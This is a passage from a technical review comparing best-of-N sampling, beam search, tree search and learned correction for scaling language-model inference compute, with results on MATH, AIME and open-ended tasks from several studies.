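Wu and colleagues prove that the accuracy of voting approaches a limit as samples accumulate. A majority vote settles on the answer that the model gives most often. If the model reaches the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, more samples make the wrong result more certain. A vote weighted by score can still pick the right answer. If the right answer scores 0.9 on average and the wrong one 0.5, their totals are in the ratio of 27 to 20. Search can raise the limit because it changes how often the system produces each answer, and this may be why REBASE levelled off at a higher accuracy than sampling.

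The two studies partly agree on the effect of difficulty. REBASE and sampling did about equally well on the problems labeled easiest in the MATH dataset, and REBASE was clearly better on the rest. In Snell and colleagues' tests, beam search fell behind sampling on easy problems. REBASE may have avoided this because it prunes weaker prefixes less aggressively, but the studies also used different models, scorers and definitions of difficulty. Both found that generating extra text only to improve a score uses too much compute. Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out continuations to estimate the value of a prefix, did worse than plain sampling at every budget in Wu and colleagues' tests.

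Liu, Gao and colleagues tested a much wider range of models and scorers, with ten reference models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and seven process reward models, at budgets from 4 to 256. They compared best-of-N, beam search and diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), which splits the budget among several independent beam searches so that they can't all converge on the same opening. The table gives the best method for each size of reference model. A problem counts as easy if the model solves it in more than half of its attempts and as hard if it solves it in fewer than a tenth.

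| Size of reference model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7B | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7B to 32B | DVTS | DVTS | Beam search |
| 72B | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

The results resemble those of Snell and colleagues for small models but not for the largest model. Liu, Gao and colleagues argue that a strong model doesn't need help with each step. They also object to sorting problems by difficulty into five equal groups. Qwen2.5-72B solves 76% of the MATH problems in more than 80% of its attempts, so at least three of the five groups would contain only problems that are easy for it.

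The scorer made an even larger difference. With the Math-Shepherd scorer and two from the RLHFlow series, best-of-N usually beat search. For Llama-3.1-8B, search with these scorers did worse than a majority vote, which needs no scorer. With scorers from the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math series, search did better and improved as the budget grew. Snell and colleagues had trained their scorer on the reference model's own solutions, whereas Liu, Gao and colleagues used public scorers trained on other models' solutions. A scorer that is inaccurate on unfamiliar text does more harm in beam search, which relies on it at every step. Dalal and colleagues found a similar contrast when they ran the same beam search with two scorers.

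But the source of the training solutions can't be the whole explanation. Although training a scorer on PRM800K had failed for Snell and colleagues, Liu, Gao and colleagues report that a scorer trained on the same data, but built on a strong mathematics model, worked better across models than other scorers.

Even within this study, search with one RLHFlow scorer generated nearly twice as many tokens as search with the other, given the same reference model and budget. The scorer that favoured longer solutions had also been trained on longer ones, which averaged 333 tokens, compared with 237 for the other scorer.

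A strict token limit can change the ranking again. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) compares beam search with a budget-aware tree search, which can return to earlier branches and accounts for the tokens remaining. On the hardest level of MATH problems, with Qwen2.5-7B, beam search solved 33% with 10,000 tokens and 60% with 30,000. The budget-aware search solved 66% and 71% with the same limits.

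In this test, beam search used five beams with ten continuations each. With 50 candidates per step, a budget of 10,000 tokens allows only 200 per candidate, so many searches probably ran out of tokens before completing a solution. A narrower beam would have been a fairer comparison at that budget. The beam search figures also come from a single run.

The theory of He and colleagues gives another reason why the ranking would depend on difficulty. Their filtered beam search does better when some tokens of the right answer are improbable, but best-of-N may need fewer samples when every token is likely and the answer is fairly short. They note that this fits the pattern Snell and colleagues found.

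### Open-ended requests

All of these results come from mathematics, where answers are easy to check. There is less evidence on preference tasks, and it is less consistent. Quamar and colleagues found that their blockwise method beat best-of-30 in nearly every comparison at what they count as an equal budget, but in Mudgal and colleagues' test at fixed throughput, blockwise selection and best-of-4 were equally good on helpfulness.

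*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tests best-of-N, beam search and revision on open-ended tasks. In the beam search experiments, the system writes four continuations for each of one, two or five beams, and a judge model uses the question and a rubric to rate each unfinished answer's potential from 0 to 100. Best-of-N improved steadily with N, and revision guided by the judge improved the answers in all settings. Beam search also improved with its budget and usually beat a direct answer, but with Llama-3.1-8B it did worse than a direct answer on the RaR-Science test set, especially at small budgets.

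These comparisons use a direct answer as the baseline, so they don't show which method makes the best use of a given budget. The judge also has a rubric, an advantage that an operator rarely has for a new request.

None of these experiments includes a trained corrector such as Aligner, so how all three methods rank on open-ended requests is still unknown. The closest evidence comes from Ji and colleagues, who report that Aligner beat best-of-5 and best-of-10. By the previous section's operation count, best-of-5 with an 8B scorer takes about nine times as much compute as a single answer, while one correction by an 8B corrector takes less than three times as much. Together, these findings would favour correction, but Aligner's win depends on the unnamed reward model that selected the best-of-N answers.

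### Models that are already well trained

Preference training reduces the gain from selection but doesn't eliminate it. Quamar and colleagues applied their blockwise search to two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one fine-tuned on example answers and the other also trained with DPO. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 judged the guided answers better than the same model's ordinary answers.

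| Test | Fine-tuned on examples | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 76.8 | 73.2 |
| HarmfulQA | 87.9 | 84.5 |
| Positive film reviews | 90.0 | 73.7 |

Best-of-30 still won 62% to 77% of comparisons on the DPO model. These tests used one model family with 8 billion parameters, and much larger models may leave less room for improvement.

Liu, Gao and colleagues found that stronger models gain fewer percentage points of accuracy in mathematics. With the best method and scorer for each model, accuracy on the MATH problems rose from 26.0% to 66.2% for a 1B Llama model and from 83.8% to 91.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. The share of errors removed fell much less, from 54% for the Llama model to 49% for Qwen2.5-72B, and ranged from 47% to 68% across all ten models. If the researchers used the test problems to choose the best method and scorer, these figures are somewhat too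 high.

Search can also help models trained to reason at length. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a small model trained on 800,000 solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. With one answer per problem, it solved 92.4% of the MATH problems and 63.3% of AIME24, a harder set from a 2024 American school competition. The best search method raised these figures to 95.2% and 83.3%. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the second gain is six more problems solved.

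Search could not replace this training, however. Without it, Qwen2.5-7B reached 91.0% on the MATH problems with a 72B scorer, but only 36.7% on AIME24. Selecting among a model's attempts can't supply the right approach if the model almost never finds it.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) is a broader test, covering eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters, four reasoning datasets and more than 30 billion generated tokens. No strategy was best in every setting. Reasoning models fell into two groups that differed in how reasoning quality changed with reasoning length and problem difficulty, so a strategy that suits one reasoning model may not suit another. With the best strategy for each type of model, performance kept rising with the compute budget.

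Successive attempts also help a much stronger model when it can test its ideas. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), GPT-5 proposed improvements in a research task based on nanoGPT, a small program for training language models. The system ran the proposals in batches of 80, and GPT-5 could use the results of each batch when it proposed the next. This did about as well as best-of-80 after the first batch, and better than best-of-160 after the second and best-of-240 after the third. A corrector of open-ended answers doesn't have measured results like these to work from.

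### Whether selection and correction add up

Snell and colleagues combined revision with selection by generating several chains of revisions and choosing among the answers. At large budgets, this beat both a single chain and purely parallel sampling. They did not try revision together with beam search.

The gains from best-of-N sampling and correction don't add up, because better drafts give the corrector fewer wrong answers to fix and more correct ones to spoil. At the rates of fixing and spoiling that Welleck and colleagues found on GSM8K, a corrector would raise accuracy from 20% to 27%. If best-of-N first raised accuracy to 50%, the same corrector would lower it to 41%.

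Selecting among drafts and corrections together, as Snell and colleagues do within each chain, is safer because a harmful correction can be rejected if the scorer rates it below the draft. The scorer also has to work well on the corrector's answers. Snell and colleagues' process reward model was less effective on the revision model's answers than on the original model's, so they trained a separate scorer for the revision model's answers.

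Combining preference training with selection has a similar limit. Mudgal and colleagues got slightly better results by adding DPO to selection, but both methods relied on preference data, so a fault in data they shared could affect both.

### The three methods side by side

| Method | What it needs | What increases its gain | Evidence at a matched budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | A reward model and enough capacity for N parallel answers | An accurate reward model, good coverage, and a larger N up to the point where reward hacking begins | Ahead of beam search on easy problems (Snell and colleagues); best for a 72B model and with poorly matched scorers (Liu, Gao and colleagues) |
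| Beam search | A prefix scorer that suits the reference model, and a pause for scoring after each block | A better scorer, harder problems that are still within reach, and often a smaller reference model | Ahead at small budgets and on fairly hard problems (Snell and colleagues); a gentler tree search led sampling at every budget (Wu and colleagues) |
| Learned correction | A corrector, examples of good corrections, and time for a second pass | Weak drafts, a corrector that leaves good drafts alone, and a scorer that can reject bad corrections | Successive revisions narrowly ahead of parallel answers in mathematics, by number of answers (Snell and colleagues); no three-way result for open-ended requests |
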